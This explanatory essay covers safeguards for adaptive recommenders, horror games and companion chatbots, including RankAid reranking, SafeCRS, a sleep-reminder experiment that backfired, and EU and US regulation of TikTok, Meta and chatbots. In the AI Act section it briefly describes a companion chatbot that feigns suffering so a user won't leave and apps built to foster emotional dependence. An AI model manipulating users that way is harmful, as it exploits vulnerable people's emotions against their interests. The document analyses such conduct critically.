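Content limits have an advantage over a budget because software can enforce them every time instead of only on average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers two ways to do this. Action masks remove forbidden choices before the program picks one, and shields check the program's choice and replace it if necessary. Both depend on good labels. A studio can ask testers to rate a fixed stock of scares, but scares that a language model writes during play would need automatic ratings.

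Limits on repetition in feeds have the same difficulty. A 10% cap on each topic's share of a feed would hold even if g, the share that carries over in the feed model, were above 1. But if the labelling software recognises only 60% of frightening videos, a feed with 10% labelled as frightening would contain about 17%. The true share could be higher, because a ranker that optimises for viewing time can favour frightening videos the software misses.

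Session limits can also backfire if they cover time alone. A system that maximizes fear within half an hour is likely to use its strongest material. Designers could instead limit the total dose, measured as intensity multiplied by minutes. A limit of 120 would allow 30 minutes at intensity 4 or 15 minutes at intensity 8. This treats the two sessions as equally risky, which is doubtful, so a dose limit works best alongside a cap on intensity. It also needs a compulsory gap between sessions, or the player can start again immediately.

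### What people ask for

TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) lists likes, follows and videos watched among the signals for its feed. People produce signals constantly as they watch but state a preference only occasionally. Suppose a woman taps "not interested" on an illness video, which takes 20 points off the topic's score, and each illness video she later watches to the end adds one point back. After 20 videos, her request has no effect. Giving stated preferences more weight would only delay this, so some of them need to be rules that watch time can't override.

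In *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recommend films and games under such rules. They used a public database in which volunteers record whether a film contains things like needles or the death of an animal. If a film contains something the user needs to avoid, it gets the maximum risk score, even if the rest of the film is mild.

GPT-5.2, which had no special training for this, broke the user's rule in 35% of its top five film picks, compared with 1.2% for one of the trained models. But the trained model was somewhat less accurate: its top ten included 11% of the films that people had recommended in reply to the same request, compared with 14% for GPT-5.2.

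Human checkers found violations in about 0.4% of the top ten picks from two other trained models, compared with 0.1% and 0.2% under automatic scoring. In a separate check of 50 test cases, people judged that the films the researchers had kept as safe answers respected the rule only 74% of the time, so the database probably misses some problems. A language model had inferred the users' sensitivities from their requests, and checkers thought its choice was suitable 93% of the time. Letting people state their own sensitivities would avoid the model's errors.

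Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) object in *Recommending With, Not For* that users usually only evaluate other people's designs, often through their clicks. They argue that users should help design the system and decide how to judge it. People with health anxiety, for example, might know whether they want illness videos removed, spaced out or kept behind a warning. But they might also ask for reassuring videos that keep the worry going, so the design could not depend on their requests alone.

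### Protecting people without profiling them

A platform that forbids its software to infer fears or mental illness would have to do more than delete the label "anxious", because a recommender can adapt to a fear without labelling it. It would have to keep signals such as heart rate or the length of a pause out of the ranking, or test whether anxious people still receive more frightening content than others with the same stated interests, though it would need to know who is anxious to run that test.

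A feed that treats vulnerable people more gently has to identify them, and it can use the same information to exploit them. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible* (2025) proposes a program that balances engagement against well-being by tracking each user's emotional readiness, mood and risk, but leaves testing to future work. If a company later weakened the safety limits, the program could use this tracking data to find the users who are easiest to upset.

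Protections that apply to everyone, such as spacing out frightening videos, avoid the need to guess who is at risk but restrict some people who don't need them. Asking people to opt in also avoids guessing but misses anyone who doesn't recognise the problem. A separate program could instead detect risk, with the power only to remove or space out content, and keep its estimates from the ranker. This separation would be incomplete because the ranker could still learn something from how people react to the gentler feed.

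Because detectors produce many false alarms, the best arrangement is probably to apply mild limits to everyone, offer stronger ones on request, and use detection only to trigger measures that do little harm when applied to the wrong person.

### Reranking for people at risk

RankAid, the add-on by Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues, shows what a detection-based measure can do and what it costs. It leaves the ordinary recommender alone and adjusts the score of each item before the user sees the list:

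new score = max(0, relevance − α × v × risk + β × v × rescue)

Here v is the user's vulnerability, from 0 when she is stable to 1 in an extreme crisis. Risk is how harmful the item might be, and rescue is how likely it is to calm someone. Both also range from 0 to 1. The researchers set α and β, the strengths of the penalty and the bonus, to 0.2.

The thriller *Copycat* was assigned a risk of 0.7 and a rescue value of 0.3, and *Toy Story* a risk of 0.05 and a rescue value of 0.85. Suppose the ordinary recommender gives *Copycat* a relevance of 0.80 for one user and *Toy Story* 0.60.

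| Vulnerability | *Copycat* | *Toy Story* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

*Toy Story* moves ahead once vulnerability passes about 0.83. But if *Copycat* had started at 0.95, it would still lead, at 0.87, in the worst crisis. With these settings, the rule can close a gap of at most 0.4, so it can't guarantee that a very engaging harmful item will drop down the list. A hospital or helpline that needed that guarantee would have to raise α or ban such items.

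In the simulation, these settings were enough. The researchers used a standard set of film ratings and looked at each user's top ten recommendations.

| Vulnerability | Harmful films | Calming films | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

The accuracy measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the films a user rated highly appear near the top of the list. It fell by 26% at a vulnerability of 0.56 and by 32% at 1, which Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues call a slight and acceptable drop. It may well be acceptable in a suicidal crisis, but someone whom a detector had flagged by mistake would get a noticeably worse service for no benefit.

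No one in the study was in crisis. The researchers raised v by hand and assumed that another system would supply it in practice. A language model instructed to act as a psychologist labelled the films from their titles, genres and plot summaries, and the paper reports no check of the labels by a clinician. The model classed 18% of the catalogue as harmful. Such films made up 9.2% of the ordinary recommender's picks, so even without the formula they appeared about half as often as they would have in a random selection. The results show that the formula reorders a list as intended, but a trial would be needed to find out whether a list of cheerful films would help a suicidal person or feel dismissive.

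### A sleep reminder that increased night use

Users and the recommender may also react to a safeguard in ways that a simulation leaves out. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform boosted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. The boost ran between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and ended for each user after one reminder appeared in their feed.

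The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group used the app 15% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2% more overall. Its night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the recommender. The ordinary ranking had shown some users less celebrity material than they would have watched. When the reminders gave them a little more, they responded, and the recommender learned from it. Afterward the feed shifted toward topics that celebrity fans also tended to watch, such as games and anime, with larger shifts for more closely related topics. Viewing of live streams, which were not part of the campaign, stayed the same.

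This explanation fits the data well, but the researchers did not observe the recommender's internal updates and can't rule out that the celebrities simply made people like the app more. They report the largest shift among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but this is weak support because the differences between groups were within the margin of error. They also did not measure sleep.

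The increase itself comes from a large randomised experiment, so it is strong evidence that a well-meant change to a feed can have the opposite effect. RankAid could have the same problem. If distressed people watch the comforting videos to the end, the underlying recommender may learn how to keep distressed people watching. A company could try leaving that viewing data out of later training, but it would need to follow users for months to find out whether this worked.

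### Stopping, leaving and starting again

A stopping rule ends or softens a session when a reading gets too high, but noisy sensors can trigger it by mistake. Suppose a game takes a reading every 20 seconds for half an hour, and 5% of readings are falsely extreme. If the errors were independent, a rule that stops play after one extreme reading would interrupt 99% of sessions by mistake, and requiring three in a row would cut that to about 1%. The stricter rule would also leave a terrified player in the scene for another 40 seconds, so she also needs a stop button that works immediately and carries no penalty in the game.

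Leaving should be just as easy on a feed or in a chat, and people can ask for a reset by deleting their history. A reset changes the system's profile of a person without changing the person. In the feed model with b = 0.05 and g = 0.9, a topic settles at half the feed. A reset would cut it to 5%, but if she lingered on it as before, it would be halfway back after about seven rounds. A reset works better with a lasting rule, such as a cap on the topic.

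Human supervisors can handle cases that the rules don't cover. *Challenging Social Media Threats using Collective Well-being Aware Recommendation Algorithms* (2021) proposes a system for schools that would recognise situations far from its experience and hand control to educators or to a simpler, safer program. That seems workable for a class of 30. On a platform with a million daily users, if the system handed over one user in a thousand each day, staff would have to deal with 1,000 people a day.

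### Checks before and after release

Carroll and colleagues recommend estimating how a new recommender would shift people's preferences before anyone uses it. Their estimates made the worst system look better than it was, so a good result in simulation should justify only a small trial with volunteers.

The trial should report the average result and how many people got worse in groups that the company named in advance. Some harm can still be missing from those counts. Li and colleagues define individual harm by comparing a person's outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a different policy, and nobody can observe both. Suppose 5% of people sleep badly with either of two feeds. The new feed may have affected nobody, or it may have caused bad sleep in 2% of people and relieved it in another 2%. Switching the same people between feeds, with long gaps, could help to distinguish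 these two cases if their reactions are stable.

### A specification for an adaptive horror game

The table applies these limits to a horror game that reads heart rate. The numbers are illustrative starting points, and both fear and intensity run from 0 to 10.

| Part | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hold fear near a level the player chooses, and count overshooting four times as heavily | Partial: the spider program followed a target in 22 people, without the extra weight |
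| Intensity | Show nothing above the player's own limit, 7 unless she changes it | Arithmetic only |
| Step size | Raise intensity by one point at a time, and raise the limit only between sessions | Weak: the spider program used small steps, but no version without them |
| Excluded themes | Never show a theme the player has ruled out | Indirect: Hao and colleagues' results for film recommendations |
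| Data | Measure heart rate against her own baseline, and keep only each session's average fear and intensity | Good reasons for a baseline; no test of whether keeping less data reduces harm |
| Stopping | End a scare at once when she presses a button; after three extreme readings, show a calm scene and ask how she feels | Arithmetic only |
| Session | Stop after 45 minutes, with no more adaptive play until the next day | Indirect: anxious children improved on average with weekly hours of *MindLight* |
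| Drift | Lower the limit by a point if the same content frightens her a fifth more than it did at first | Follows from the sensitization model; the threshold is a guess |
| Follow-up | Ask about sleep and anxiety the next day, after a week and after two months | Common in therapy trials, but missing from the horror-game experiments |

The game should check with the player after three extreme readings because the sensor can't distinguish terror from delight. If she says she is having a wonderful time, the game can continue at the same intensity. If she doesn't answer, the game should stay calm.

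A studio could test the adaptive game by randomly assigning players to it or to a version with the same scares in a fixed order, which would avoid exposing anyone to a game designed to maximize fear. Suppose 2% of players sleep badly for a week after the fixed version and 4% do after the adaptive one. The studio would need about 1,140 players in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 30 times as many as took part in the experiments on *Vanish*, *Half-Life 2* and *Code: Terror* combined.

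## Legal limits and how they are enforced

Regulators have begun to demand some of these limits, which companies can also adopt by choice. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes the loop in which the feed recommends more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it. The Commission thinks this can harm people when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image.

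### The case against TikTok's feed

The Commission's case is that TikTok did not properly comply with two articles that apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains, Article 34 requires these platforms to assess each year the serious risks their design creates, including risks to users' mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means.

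TikTok acknowledged the problem of repetition in 2021 and again in its 2025 risk report. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) mainly criticizes TikTok for measuring the wrong thing. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, spaces out videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether a user still gets five such videos in a row.

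The Commission found TikTok's safeguards ineffective. Officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, 2026). The Commission explained that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026). This fits the audits in which watch time determined how much of the feed was about mental health.

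Investigators deliberately chose about 20,000 videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, and analysed them with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. This is sensible, but it means outside researchers can't check the results. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply.

The Commission has to show that TikTok handled a foreseeable risk badly, but it doesn't have to prove that the feed made any particular person worse off. This is much easier than showing that all three conditions for a harmful loop are met, and it suits a field where the platforms hold most of the data. However, it also makes a final decision against TikTok weak evidence that its feed causes depression.

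*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach. The Commission also wants the algorithm tested regularly. Dropping viewing time would be the biggest change, although TikTok could still infer a person's fears from likes and follows. TikTok rejects the Commission's findings and says it gives people "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its global annual turnover.

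This was the third preliminary finding against TikTok in 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) covers the first, from February, which concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommender. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll and adding effective breaks. TikTok called that finding "categorically false and entirely meritless". McNeil's *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (2026) describes the July finding, which was about strangers seeing minors' accounts.

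None of the three had led to a final decision by mid-November. *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reports that TikTok could face a fine over the rabbit holes next year and that the Commission is separately investigating similar effects on Facebook and Instagram.

### Rules the EU has proposed

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. The word "solely" leaves a large loophole, because a platform could add one other signal and give it very little weight.

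The proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would cover adults too. It would replace the EU's main law against unfair selling and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It isn't law, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states had taken a position when the Commission published it. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban manipulative interface tricks, require an off switch for addictive features and ban loot boxes for minors. Fines for cross-border abuses could reach 6% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

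In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the proposal still relies too much on users to protect themselves. An off switch, like any opt-in protection, doesn't help people who don't recognise the problem, and turning off autoplay would leave the ranking unchanged.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The AI Act, a separate EU law, has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. Breaking a ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to show four things:

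- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She therefore makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the system doesn't use a manipulative technique.

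A company can be in breach without having intended the harm. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, psychological harm and harm that builds up over time both count, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. By these criteria a severe depression would qualify, but a bad night's sleep almost certainly would not.

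| System | Best argument for a breach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Video feed | It repeats distressing videos to children, and age is a listed vulnerability | Ranking by watch time may not count as exploiting their age, and harm is hard to trace to the feed |
| Horror game for adults | It responds to bodily signals that the player doesn't control | She chose to be frightened, and fear alone is not a distorted decision |
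| Companion chatbot | It pretends to suffer so that a user won't leave | Staying another minute is not significant harm |

The horror game is the least likely of the three to break the bans. Even if it gave a player months of nightmares, it would not necessarily have distorted her decisions. Her fears don't count as a listed vulnerability unless a phobia is severe enough to be a disability. The game might break the bans if it secretly used her fear to make her keep playing or spend money. The Act's preamble mentions virtual reality as a technology that could make subliminal manipulation easier.

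A companion chatbot is a stronger candidate, because months of false emotional appeals could leave a person dependent and cut off from friends. The guidelines include an example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent, with suicidal behaviour among the possible harms. They also describe a game that studies each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Both systems are built to have these effects. A feed that falls into a harmful loop only because it optimizes for watch time is harder to fit to the wording, although an effect can be enough even if it was not the aim.

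The preamble exempts lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's explicit consent, so a therapist could still use an adaptive virtual spider to treat a fear of spiders.

### Emotion recognition and health data

The AI Act also restricts systems that infer emotions from biometric data, including bodily signals such as heart rate. It bans them in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it classes them as high-risk, so they must be tested and documented, though the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these requirements. An organisation that uses such a system must also tell the people exposed to it.

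These rules would cover a horror game that infers fear from a heart-rate monitor. They don't cover a chatbot that infers despair from typed words, because the guidelines don't count text as biometric data. They probably don't cover a feed that learns from a user's pauses either. The law is strictest about body sensors, but the most worrying evidence of harm comes from feeds and chatbots.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, fills part of this gap. It prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Heart rate can be health data if it reveals something about a player's health. It counts as specially protected biometric data only if the company uses it to identify the player, which a game doesn't need to do.

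In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the legal protection of sensitive data extends to sensitive facts that a company could infer indirectly. A company would therefore need a legal exception to label someone "probably depressed". It is less clear whether the protection applies when a recommender stores only unlabelled numbers that lead it to send sad videos to depressed people. The Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting advertisements with profiles based on sensitive data, but the ban doesn't cover ordinary recommendations. For those, very large platforms must offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling.

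### American verdicts and what they changed

In the United States, most of the pressure has come from lawsuits. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. According to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), this was the first time a US jury had held major social media companies liable for addictive design. TikTok had settled before the trial.

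New Mexico won much more from Meta in a two-stage case, which the blogger rawveg describes in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*. In March 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties, $5,000 for each of about 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to repair the damage, including $420 million for treating young people. He found that Meta's platforms were "a cause of and substantial contributing factor to" the state's youth mental health crisis.

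But he granted no relief on "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". Meta has to pay for treatment and make some narrower changes to its products, but it can leave its ranking as it is. The $567 million is about a day's revenue for Meta, which took in roughly $200 billion in 2025. Unless many other states win similar orders, Meta would lose little by paying and continuing as before.

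*Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026) reports that four states are suing Meta in a trial that began in Oakland in August, and that the case could lead to restrictions on infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations. Larry Magid, a safety advocate who sits on Meta's advisory councils, told Sataua that he had tried a chronological Facebook feed, found it boring and gone back to the algorithm. Many adults would probably do the same, so a court that banned personalisation for everyone would make their feeds less enjoyable.

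### Whether a feed is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how legislators can regulate feeds. California's SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors feeds personalised from their past behaviour unless a parent consents. The law also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block these provisions. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*.

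The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated content moderation as protected expression. Davila accepted that a decision to ban self-harm videos expresses a value, but he wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". This was a reasonable reading, because the justices in *Moody* had expressly left open whether feeds that respond only to what users do online are protected. His ruling was preliminary, and he decided only that the companies were unlikely to win. Higher courts could overturn it, as well as the verdict in Los Angeles and the order in New Mexico.

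The mirror comparison helps California on free speech but could hurt people who sue over harm, because a harmful loop requires the feed to change the person, and a mirror doesn't change whoever looks into it. The companies are also in an awkward position, because they call the feed their own expression under the First Amendment but also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what other people post. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" video. It held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them.

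### Companion chatbot laws

New York and California have laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule on suicidal thinking. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000.

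A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours and 50 minutes every night would never get the reminder. Neither law addresses what companies train their chatbots to maximize. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed this restriction. SB 243 exempts video game characters that discuss only the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm, so a monster that taunts a player about her heart rate would probably be exempt.

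### Disputed causes

Critics of the American verdicts doubt that social media caused the harm. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), argues that social media isn't inherently harmful to children and seriously affects only a small group. He cites the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a few people who can't stop despite serious impairment, but not for most users. Masnick's argument is consistent with the small average effects in the feed trials. It is a good argument against banning feeds for everyone, but a weaker one against a lawsuit by someone who may belong to the small group. Nesi, however, thinks that using the word "addiction" precisely strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable.

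It is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular person's illness. Suppose 5% of teenagers would become severely depressed without a certain feed and 7% do with it. Among 1,000 teenage users, 70 would become severely depressed, and the feed would have caused 20 of those cases, or 29%. If a court had only these statistics and asked whether the feed more probably than not caused a given teenager's depression, it would have to answer no in all 70 cases. Evidence about the individual could change the answer. A regulator can act on the 20 extra cases without knowing which teenagers they are, which is a strong reason to prefer regulation to lawsuits for this kind of harm.

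TikTok may hold some of the missing evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose that group at random, comparing it with other users would show how the changes affected what people watched, and health records or surveys could show the effects on the people themselves. US senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026.

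Masnick also argues that the lawsuits present editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects, and so get around Section 230. Content does matter, since the same ranking and endless scroll would be unlikely to make anyone suicidal if the posts were knitting patterns. But on the Commission's theory, the harm comes from repetition, which is controlled by the ranking rather than by any single uploader. A court could accept that theory and still worry that platforms would respond by hiding helpful posts about depression along with harmful ones.

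### Biofeedback games for adults

Few specific rules apply to a horror game that an adult plays at home with a heart-rate monitor. A typical studio doesn't run a platform with 45 million users, so Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act don't cover it. The AI Act's duty to tell people about emotion recognition falls on organisations that use a system professionally. If the game runs entirely on the player's own computer, there may be no such organisation. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that video games are protected speech and struck down a Californian ban on selling violent ones to minors. A law limiting how frightening a game for adults may be would have little chance of surviving a court challenge there.

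General laws still apply. The GDPR covers a studio that collects European players' heart rates, and Washington State's health privacy law covers health information that companies infer with algorithms. Consumer law forbids studios from misleading players about what a game does.

A new EU directive on defective products may matter more. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised psychological damage. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a defect caused the damage, courts can presume that it did, provided the claimant shows that this is likely.

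A player who developed an anxiety disorder after months of playing a game that kept getting more intense could therefore have a claim, although the studio would point out that she bought the game to be frightened. Her best evidence would be a record showing that the game's intensity rose as her anxiety worsened. If the studio protected her privacy by storing only each session's average fear and intensity, the data would still show the escalation but not which scares caused it.
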